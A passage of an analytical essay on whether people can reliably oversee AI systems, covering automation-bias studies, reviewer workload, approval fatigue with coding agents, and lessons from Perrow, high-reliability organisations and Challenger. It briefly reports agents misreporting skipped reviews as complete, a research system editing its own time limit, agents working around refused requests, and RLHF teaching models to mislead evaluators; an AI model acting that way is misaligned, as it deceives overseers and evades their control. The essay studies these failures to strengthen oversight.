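Programmers fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between the programmers who checked something and those who checked something relevant. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would immediately show a balance other than zero. Many participants instead asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests. In five cases, a programmer produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what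 it meant.

Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect on the share they fixed, which is a problem for companies that hope their staff will learn to supervise agents by using them a lot.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect takes time once it has been found, so this difference does not show that the others would have succeeded with five more minutes. The successful programmers also spent more of their time not typing (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Typing speed did not distinguish the two groups.

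Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other, since people who generally claimed to be thorough were not measurably more thorough than anyone else.

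Seeing the agent fail seems to have made people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, programmers fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Bahner and colleagues also found that people check an aid more carefully after they have seen it fail. But Dissanayake and colleagues are right to call their result suggestive, because the group that had a task in between included only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 per cent.

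The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Participants did not check more often in the second half, but their checks were more often relevant and they understood the results better. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect a trap. A third of the tasks did contain traps, and people who expect faults find more of them. At work, where silent defects might be much rarer, the programmers would probably do worse. On the other hand, another participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant.

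### Do training and warnings help?

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an often-cited experiment on radiologists. By Sánchez's account, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI. It rated the first ten correctly, to win their trust, and got 12 of the next 40 wrong. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent, and even very experienced ones' fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

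One response is to teach doctors about AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In 2025 the doctors diagnosed six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

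Doctors given only sound recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups scored the same on those cases, the gap on the three cases with faulty advice was about 28 points.

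As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that training did not prevent the harm, but it does not show that training was useless. Because the trial also had no group working without AI, it cannot show whether doctors given faulty advice did worse than they would have with no advice.

Other experiments do compare people's performance with and without AI, and wrong advice usually makes it worse. In one, described by Sánchez, ten British mammogram readers found 71 per cent of a set of cancers unaided and 39 per cent with an AI that failed to flag them. In a larger American survey by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate at baseline. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a normal AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging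 bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* dates that survey to 2022 and early 2023, before most doctors had used a language model.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tried helping doctors during the task. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. The nudge combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests with a traffic-light rating of accuracy beside each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

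That is a worthwhile gain, though the interval also includes very small gains. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, but the traffic light seems more likely to have made the difference, because it showed the doctors which cases needed attention. The light was in effect a check on ChatGPT by three other models, and it should work as long as they do not share ChatGPT's mistakes. If they do, the light will be green beside a wrong answer, and a doctor who has learned to trust the light may look even less closely.

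### Are some people simply better at it?

If some people reliably catch errors, an organisation could choose them as overseers. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) seems to offer some support for this. In the study, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-ray cases with written advice, which was wrong in two of them. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent overcame the wrong advice both times, and another 28 per cent got the diagnosis wrong both times. Among the other doctors, the figures were 17 and 42 per cent.

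The researchers took this as a sign that individuals differ widely. But each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice, so luck alone would produce almost the same spread. If every radiologist had an even chance of overcoming each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would succeed both times and a quarter would fail both times. If each of the other doctors had a 38 per cent chance, 14 per cent would succeed both times and 38 per cent would fail both times. Some doctors may be talented overseers, but finding them would take far more than two cases each. The difference between the two specialities is better evidence, and it suggests that knowledge of the task helps doctors overcome wrong advice.

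The experiment also presented the same advice as coming either from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it was labelled as AI, but when it was wrong, they followed it just as often under either label. Doctors' stated distrust of AI is therefore a poor guide to how they will act. Part of the problem is not specific to AI, since wrong advice did as much harm when it was attributed to a radiologist.

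### Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

If blind checks help nurses, it seems sensible to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Half of Schlicker's participants did this. They classified each heart sound and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

Judging first did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it. In the last ten recordings, participants who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference could be due to chance, since each group had only 24 people and their scores varied a lot. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about −2 to 27 points. The AI was wrong about all ten recordings, so everyone who changed an answer to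 match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

A larger study suggests the opposite. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes work by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. They ranged from members of the public to primary care doctors. Those who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Even doctors did so, and the effect was particularly strong when an explanation came with the recommendation.

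These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Xu measured deference, which helps when the AI is right, while Schlicker measured accuracy as the AI got worse. The heart-sound AI also gave only an answer, "normal" or "abnormal", while the skin AI gave reasons for its answer. Perhaps forming a view first helps a doctor resist an argument, but helps little if that view was shaky. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

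Cognitive forcing also differs from a blind check by two people. Two nurses who calculate different doses have to find out why, whereas a doctor who disagrees with an AI settles the matter alone and can simply accept the AI's answer. A hospital could turn judging first into a proper blind check by recording the doctor's first answer and sending disagreements to a third party. That would take time, as cognitive forcing already does, although Schlicker and colleagues think that forming an independent view may at least help doctors keep their skills. On present evidence, asking people to judge first is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

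### Why convincing answers are harder to judge

People often take fluency as a sign of competence. A colleague who explains a diagnosis clearly and in detail has usually thought about it, but a language model can explain a wrong diagnosis just as clearly. In Xu's study, the AI's explanations improved the accuracy of members of the public by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more than doctors did. Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

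This result is more favourable to doctors than those of the trials by Qazi and Schlicker, possibly because of the task. Doctors diagnosing a skin condition can check the explanation against the picture. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

Training can make an AI system's errors harder for people to catch. Developers commonly adjust language models using people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that people approve of, whether or not they are right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that this kind of training could make a model better at convincing evaluators without making it better at the task, so the evaluators approved more wrong answers. The models were small by current standards, but any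 training on human approval creates the same incentive. Such training also makes the reviewer's mistakes and the AI's mistakes statistically dependent, because it favours the errors that reviewers tend to miss.

Explanations can still be useful if they give the reader something to check. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports an experiment in which doctors who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning were about 12 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI, while those who saw an ordinary answer were only 5 points more accurate. But in Jabbour's study, a biased model's predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations recovered just 2.3 of those points, a difference small enough to be chance. Step-by-step reasoning lets an expert find the step that is wrong. It helps much less if the reader cannot judge the steps, and not at all if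 the written reasoning hides the real source of the error.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The error rates in these experiments are far higher than those of most systems people use. In Qazi's trial, half of the cases in the faulty recommendations group contained errors, as did 30 per cent of the later mammograms in Dratsch's study. Researchers need many errors because a study with one error in a thousand cases would take years. People would probably catch a smaller share of rare errors, for the reasons that apply to baggage screeners and radiologists, so the experiments probably overestimate the share people catch in practice. They also exaggerate the total harm, because doctors using a more accurate AI would see fewer errors that could mislead them.

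Most of the trials also use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* observes. A doctor reading a vignette cannot examine the patient, order another test or see the patient again next week, and nobody suffers if the answer is wrong. Real consultations offer more chances to correct an error, but they also involve more fatigue and interruption.

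*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot called PreA with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatments did not differ significantly. This is somewhat reassuring, because the doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot, so the result cannot show that they would have caught its mistakes.

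Schlicker's participants still rejected most of the AI's wrong answers, even in the last ten recordings, and radiologists in the X-ray study overcame about half of the wrong advice. A check that catches half of all errors is worth having if errors do serious harm and the check takes little effort. It is not enough for the company that can tolerate only one failure in 100,000 irreversible decisions. If its reviewers caught 39 per cent of faults, as the programmers did, the AI could make at most about one faulty decision in 60,000. If all its reviewers were as good as the advanced programmers, the AI could make about one in 43,000. Either way, nearly all the reliability has to come from the AI or from other safeguards.

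## Can reviewers keep up with AI agents?

The programmers who fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects supervised one agent on one task at a time. At work, a person may have several agents running at once, and any of them can pause for permission while the person is reviewing another. Whether that person has time to review properly depends largely on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes to review.

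### How much review fits into an hour

A reviewer's load is the fraction of their time that reviewing would take:

load = (agents × requests per agent per hour × minutes per review) / 60.

Suppose five agents each ask one reviewer for approval six times an hour, and a proper review takes three minutes. The 30 requests that arrive each hour then need 90 minutes of review. At three minutes each, the reviewer gets through 20 of them, so the queue grows by ten an hour and reaches 80 by the end of an eight-hour day. To keep up with all 30, the reviewer can spend only two minutes on each.

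Queues also form at loads below 1, because requests arrive irregularly. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait before a review begins is

minutes per review × load / (1 − load).

With three-minute reviews, an agent waits an average of three minutes at a load of 0.5 and 27 minutes at a load of 0.9. Anyone whose job is to keep the agents busy will feel pressure to hurry long before the queue becomes unmanageable.

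Three minutes per review may also be too short. Programmers who found and fixed a silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average. If each review took that long, a single agent requesting six reviews an hour would create 64.8 minutes of work per hour, a load of 1.08.

Adding a second reviewer cuts each reviewer's load to 0.75 but doubles the wage bill. The two reviewers look at different requests, so each request still gets only one check, and each reviewer sees only part of what the agents are doing.

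Reviewers can save time by reading only a sample of the requests. A reviewer who reads a random two-thirds of them can still spend three minutes on each, but every fault in the unread third gets through. If they catch 39 per cent of the faults in the requests they read, they catch 26 per cent of all faults. Sampling is more useful for estimating how often an agent goes wrong. If reviewers check n random actions and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 actions without finding a fault. That would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each, and the calculation assumes that they never miss a fault.

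Batching saves the time a reviewer spends recalling what an agent is doing. If recalling takes one of the three minutes spent on each request, five requests from the same agent take 11 minutes together instead of 15, and the load falls from 1.5 to 1.1. But while the batch builds up, the agent must either wait or build on unapproved work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original error. In the larger of the two collections of runs, the error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through, and another 67 per cent of the run passed before it showed. These figures are provisional because no person systematically checked the model's records, but they suggest that a reviewer who looks only at the end will often find that most of the work rests on an early mistake.

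### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

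| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer doubled, although the researchers attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI in their main estimate. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company sent much of the rest to automated reviewers.

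Yet nothing obvious went wrong. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. call the merge rate "essentially flat", but it fell from 91 to 85 per cent.

These figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they do little to show that the reviews were still effective. Reviewers help decide what gets merged, so lenient reviewing raises the merge rate. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a silent defect can go unnoticed for longer than the study lasted. The share of reverts also hides their growth, because reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8-fold. Revert rates could also have stayed flat because the old reviews had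 never caught many serious defects, in which case the company lost little by cutting back on them.

A reviewer who approves code without comment may still have read it. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review. Some reviewers were evidently still reading. But when a reviewer approved without comment, the data don't show whether they had read a sound change and had nothing to add, or had clicked "approve" to clear the queue.

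AI developers face the same problem with their own code. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, by the company's own count. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote Anthropic's prediction that if its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck". A bottleneck is the safer outcome, because the work waits for the reviewers. The software company partly avoided one by letting more code bypass its reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. That is one person's remark, but they also analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that human review comments per line fell as output grew.

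### What an approval tells you

Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file outside the project. Users who see many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had switched on "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), which lets the agent act without asking. Users accepted that risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises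 whatever code the file contains. Because the study covered only cases where something went wrong, it cannot show how often users approve requests carelessly.

The share of requests that users approve is, by itself, a poor measure of how carefully they review them. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100 per cent. To tell them apart, a developer would need to plant faults and see who catches them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A product that uses past approvals to decide when to ask could therefore ask less often because its users were tired.

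Refusing requests can also add to a reviewer's workload. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit. If a reviewer refuses one request in five and each refusal leads to a new request, the total rises by a quarter, and approving requests becomes the quickest way to get through the queue.

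*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents with the research literature and found that the agents depended heavily on user approval. Often the only alternative was to let another AI system approve the actions, with little or no user control.

### How much review do deployed agents get?

Wang and colleagues cite two figures which suggest that people supervise agents closely. In 68 per cent of deployed systems, the agent runs for at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74 per cent of systems rely mainly on human evaluation. Both figures come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or on trial. The 74 per cent figure describes how teams judge whether an agent works well, not whether a person approves its actions. Ten steps can take an agent seconds or hours, so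 the 68 per cent figure does not measure how often a person had to check its work.

The survey ran from July to October 2025, many respondents probably came from the researchers' own networks, and every question was optional. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They explain the short runs by saying that teams gave up some of what the agents could do in exchange for control, because reliability was their biggest difficulty. An organisation that lets its agents run for longer gives up some of that control.

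*READY or Not* (2026) treats review as a cost to minimise. After an agent finishes a case, a rule either accepts the result or passes it to a person. If running the agent costs k per case, a review costs h, and people review a share s of the cases, the average cost per case is k + sh, so the cheapest acceptable rule is the one with the smallest s that still meets a chosen reliability target. Wang and colleagues report that two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of cases to reach the same target, probably because the rule could pick out one system's doubtful cases more easily than the other's.

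For the five agents, those shares would cut the load from 1.5 to 0.59 or 0.44, which one person could manage. But the target was only 76 per cent, so almost a quarter of cases could still go wrong. The method also assumes that the decision on a result can wait until the agent has finished, which would be too late if the agent had deleted a database.

### Before, during and after

People can supervise an agent without approving every step. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, distinguishes steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works and auditing what it did afterwards. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on ordinary tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a graph. The researchers examine the outputs and logs afterwards rather than watching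 the agents work. They have found that some tasks that looked complete depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference.

Auditors can take their time and see the whole run, but they arrive too late to prevent anything. The laboratory's researchers also designed the tasks, so they know what an acceptable method looks like. Most users don't know this, and an agent's own account may mislead them. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Nolan Smyth and colleagues in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap.

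Monitoring gives people a chance to step in before the harm is done. In 72 per cent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. But a person would have to spot that evidence among reasoning, commands and messages that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. In the same study, an AI model judged from the logs that human review could have reached the error in only 31 of the 95 runs and was never the most direct remedy. Nobody tested this by rerunning the agents with a person watching.

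Steering takes the least time per action, because one decision about permissions covers everything the agent does later, but the user has to foresee what could go wrong. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research and gave its experiments a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than the task required.

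Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. A pause button gives reviewers some control, but they also need to be able to tell when to press it.

### Does the design of agents wear out their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that current agents degrade the oversight they depend on. In their account, a user has to pursue their own goal, judge each of the agent's requests as an expert would, and keep track of a plan that may change at any moment. Under that strain, people fall back on quick rules, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Users also lose skill, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. This may in turn make the agents worse, because developers train models on human feedback,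 and tired or deskilled users give worse feedback.

The first part of this argument is well supported. Approval fatigue, the reports of file trouble and the silent approvals at the software company all fit it. There is less evidence for skill loss, and much of it comes from older automation and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. The feedback loop is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet shown that it occurs in practice. Passi is an author of both this paper and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so agreement between the two papers should not count as independent support.

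An engineer might reply that a reviewer, like a manager, doesn't need to watch every step, and could instead judge the finished work and approve only the few actions that are hard to undo. Some products already work roughly like this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and Claude Code, when it runs in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer), interrupt the user only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can freely edit files in the user's project but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could loosen their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off other confirmations.

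If this approach leaves only one in ten of the 30 hourly requests needing approval, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each and still have a load of 0.5. Harmful actions also make up a larger share of the requests that remain. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and all the harmful ones are among the tenth that need approval, they make up one in 100 of the actions reviewed. The reviewer described earlier, who has a d′ of 2 and considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, would then catch 84 per cent of them instead of 44 per cent.

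Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, since they recommend well-chosen points of friction themselves. They still object to the other half of the reply, because they deny that people can reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. The defects that the programmers missed support them, as do the laboratory's plausible results from flawed methods. Supervising outcomes works where a good test exists and someone can undo work that fails it. It works badly in research, including research on whether an AI system is safe, because the result is only as trustworthy as the method.

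Requiring approval only for irreversible actions also depends on somebody knowing in advance which actions are irreversible. Reading a confidential file changes nothing on the computer, but if the agent then sends the contents elsewhere, nobody can take them back. At PocketOS, such a rule would have worked only if whoever wrote it had known that the agent's access token could delete the company's data.

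## Can an organisation be more reliable than its members?

No single engineer can know everything an AI agent's access token might let it destroy. A company can spread that knowledge across many people, rehearse its response to failures and change its rules after each one, so it could in principle be more reliable than anyone who works there. Airlines seem to have achieved this. Pilots, mechanics and air-traffic controllers make errors every day, yet the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted only seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, about one in 5.8 million.

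Since the 1980s, sociologists have disagreed about whether other hazardous technologies can match that. Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong.

### Why Perrow thought some accidents were unavoidable

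Perrow began with a position paper on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, as he recalls in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts systems by interactive complexity and tight coupling, which he also explains in a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*.

A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot quickly understand. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, a fault in one stage can show up somewhere unexpected. An assembly line is linear, because a breakdown halfway along does not interact with one near the end. A system is tightly coupled if there is little slack between its steps. The steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay,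 and missing parts or people can be replaced only if the designers provided substitutes.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

A university is complex, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, so nobody can contain a breach, but engineers can understand why it failed. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a system accident or normal accident. He called such accidents normal because the possibility is built into the system, though they may be very rare.

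At Three Mile Island, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and failed to shut. A newly installed light showed that the valve had received the command to shut, and the operators took this to mean that it had shut. Cooling water was escaping, but the operators thought from their instruments that the reactor had too much of it, so they cut back the emergency cooling, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. Perrow thinks all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of the four by itself.

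Complexity and tight coupling also need opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. In a complex system, only operators close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small failures, so they need the freedom to act. Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign any complex, tightly coupled system that could kill hundreds of people in one accident.

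Perrow does not count the chemical leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers made large, avoidable mistakes. He blames many such accidents on pressure to produce and on investigators who find fault with operators, which spares the company an expensive redesign.

### What did the successful organisations do?

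The Berkeley group studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and companies that ran power grids and nuclear plants. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the findings into five practices, which Dietterich summarises.

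- Staff are preoccupied with failure. They report every mistake, study near misses, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They are reluctant to simplify. People with different training offer competing explanations of an odd event, and colleagues regularly try to find fault with the accepted one.
- They are sensitive to operations. A small group always keeps track of the whole system and asks whether known causes explain what it is doing.
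- They are committed to resilience. Teams practise handling surprises by combining familiar procedures in new ways.
- They let authority move. Anyone can raise the alarm and halt operations, and a decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

The last practice answers Perrow's dilemma. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that this works because the sailor can only abort the landing, which is nearly always safe since the sky around a carrier is usually empty. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport might fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway, and some nearly have. Anybody can be given the power to stop a process if stopping it is safe, but otherwise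 they need to know what the rest of the system is doing.

It is also unclear how reliable these organisations were. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that nearly every hazardous organisation would qualify, because one can imagine a disaster at any second of the day. They add that the accident rate for carrier landings is rather high. The standard is also low because a clean record over 30,000 chances of disaster shows only that the disaster rate is probably below one in 10,000. The same limit applies to sampling an agent's actions.

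### A test on nuclear weapons

In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. If the high-reliability theory were right, it should have held there, because the armed forces had strict discipline, plenty of backup systems and strong reasons to avoid an accident. His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* describes three incidents from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

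At Vandenberg air base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. Nobody responsible had considered how the Soviet Union might interpret a launch from that base. At Malmstrom in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation. When investigators came, somebody altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. On 28 October, the command responsible for air defence was told that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa in Florida. Officers did not discover that a radar operator had loaded a test tape of a simulated attack until no explosion followed.

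Sagan found that the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and that commands repeated the same accident-prone operations during a nuclear alert in 1973. He attributes this to conflicting interests within organisations. Leaders prefer to blame an operator, because firing one is easier than changing a procedure, so operators learn not to report incidents, which is the opposite of the first Berkeley practice.

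In one of his examples, the Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling over its radar station at Thule in Greenland as a backup, to check whether a loss of contact meant an attack or just a broken link. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the station, the backup itself could have caused a loss of contact that looked like an attack.

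Leveson and colleagues observe that these near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its many defences worked, since no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Neither theory predicts how many near misses there should be. Sagan's evidence about learning is stronger, because the Berkeley group's theory predicts that an organisation will study its near misses and change, and these commands did not learn from theirs despite having the discipline and the backups.

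### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Near misses can mislead people even when nobody hides them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings, but on the second flight, in 1981, it did. They analysed the damage, judged that the ring had still had a margin of safety, and noted that a second ring backed it up. Because the shuttle had returned safely, they came to expect such damage. When later flights came back with worse damage, they reasoned the same way. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found little sign that managers had knowingly gambled with lives. In her account, people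 mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the earlier ones.

The evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying. They had seen serious O-ring damage after the coldest previous launch, but also some after a warm one, so temperature did not seem to explain it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights with no damage to the comparison. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the twenty flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. NASA had this information, but its managers asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, and the company's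 managers then overruled the engineers.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines what AI developers could learn from past disasters. It uses this meeting to argue that objectors need protection and some real power over the decision, as well as permission to object.

Challenger also shows how far an organisation can overestimate its own reliability. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, and working engineers at about one in 100. By the time the shuttle retired, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68. Insulating foam, which had been falling off the fuel tank for two decades, caused the second loss, of Columbia in 2003.

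An organisation that works with new technology has to accept some anomalies, so it would be unfair to conclude that NASA should have refused to fly with unsolved problems. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed flights despite potential problems that NASA had not fully resolved. The hard part is telling which anomalies are dangerous, and a safe return is weak evidence that an anomaly is harmless.

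### What both theories leave out

Perrow studied accidents and the Berkeley group studied successes, so neither compared organisations that failed with similar ones that did not. Perrow criticises accident investigators for the same omission, saying they blame whatever conditions they find without checking whether other plants had the same conditions but no accident.
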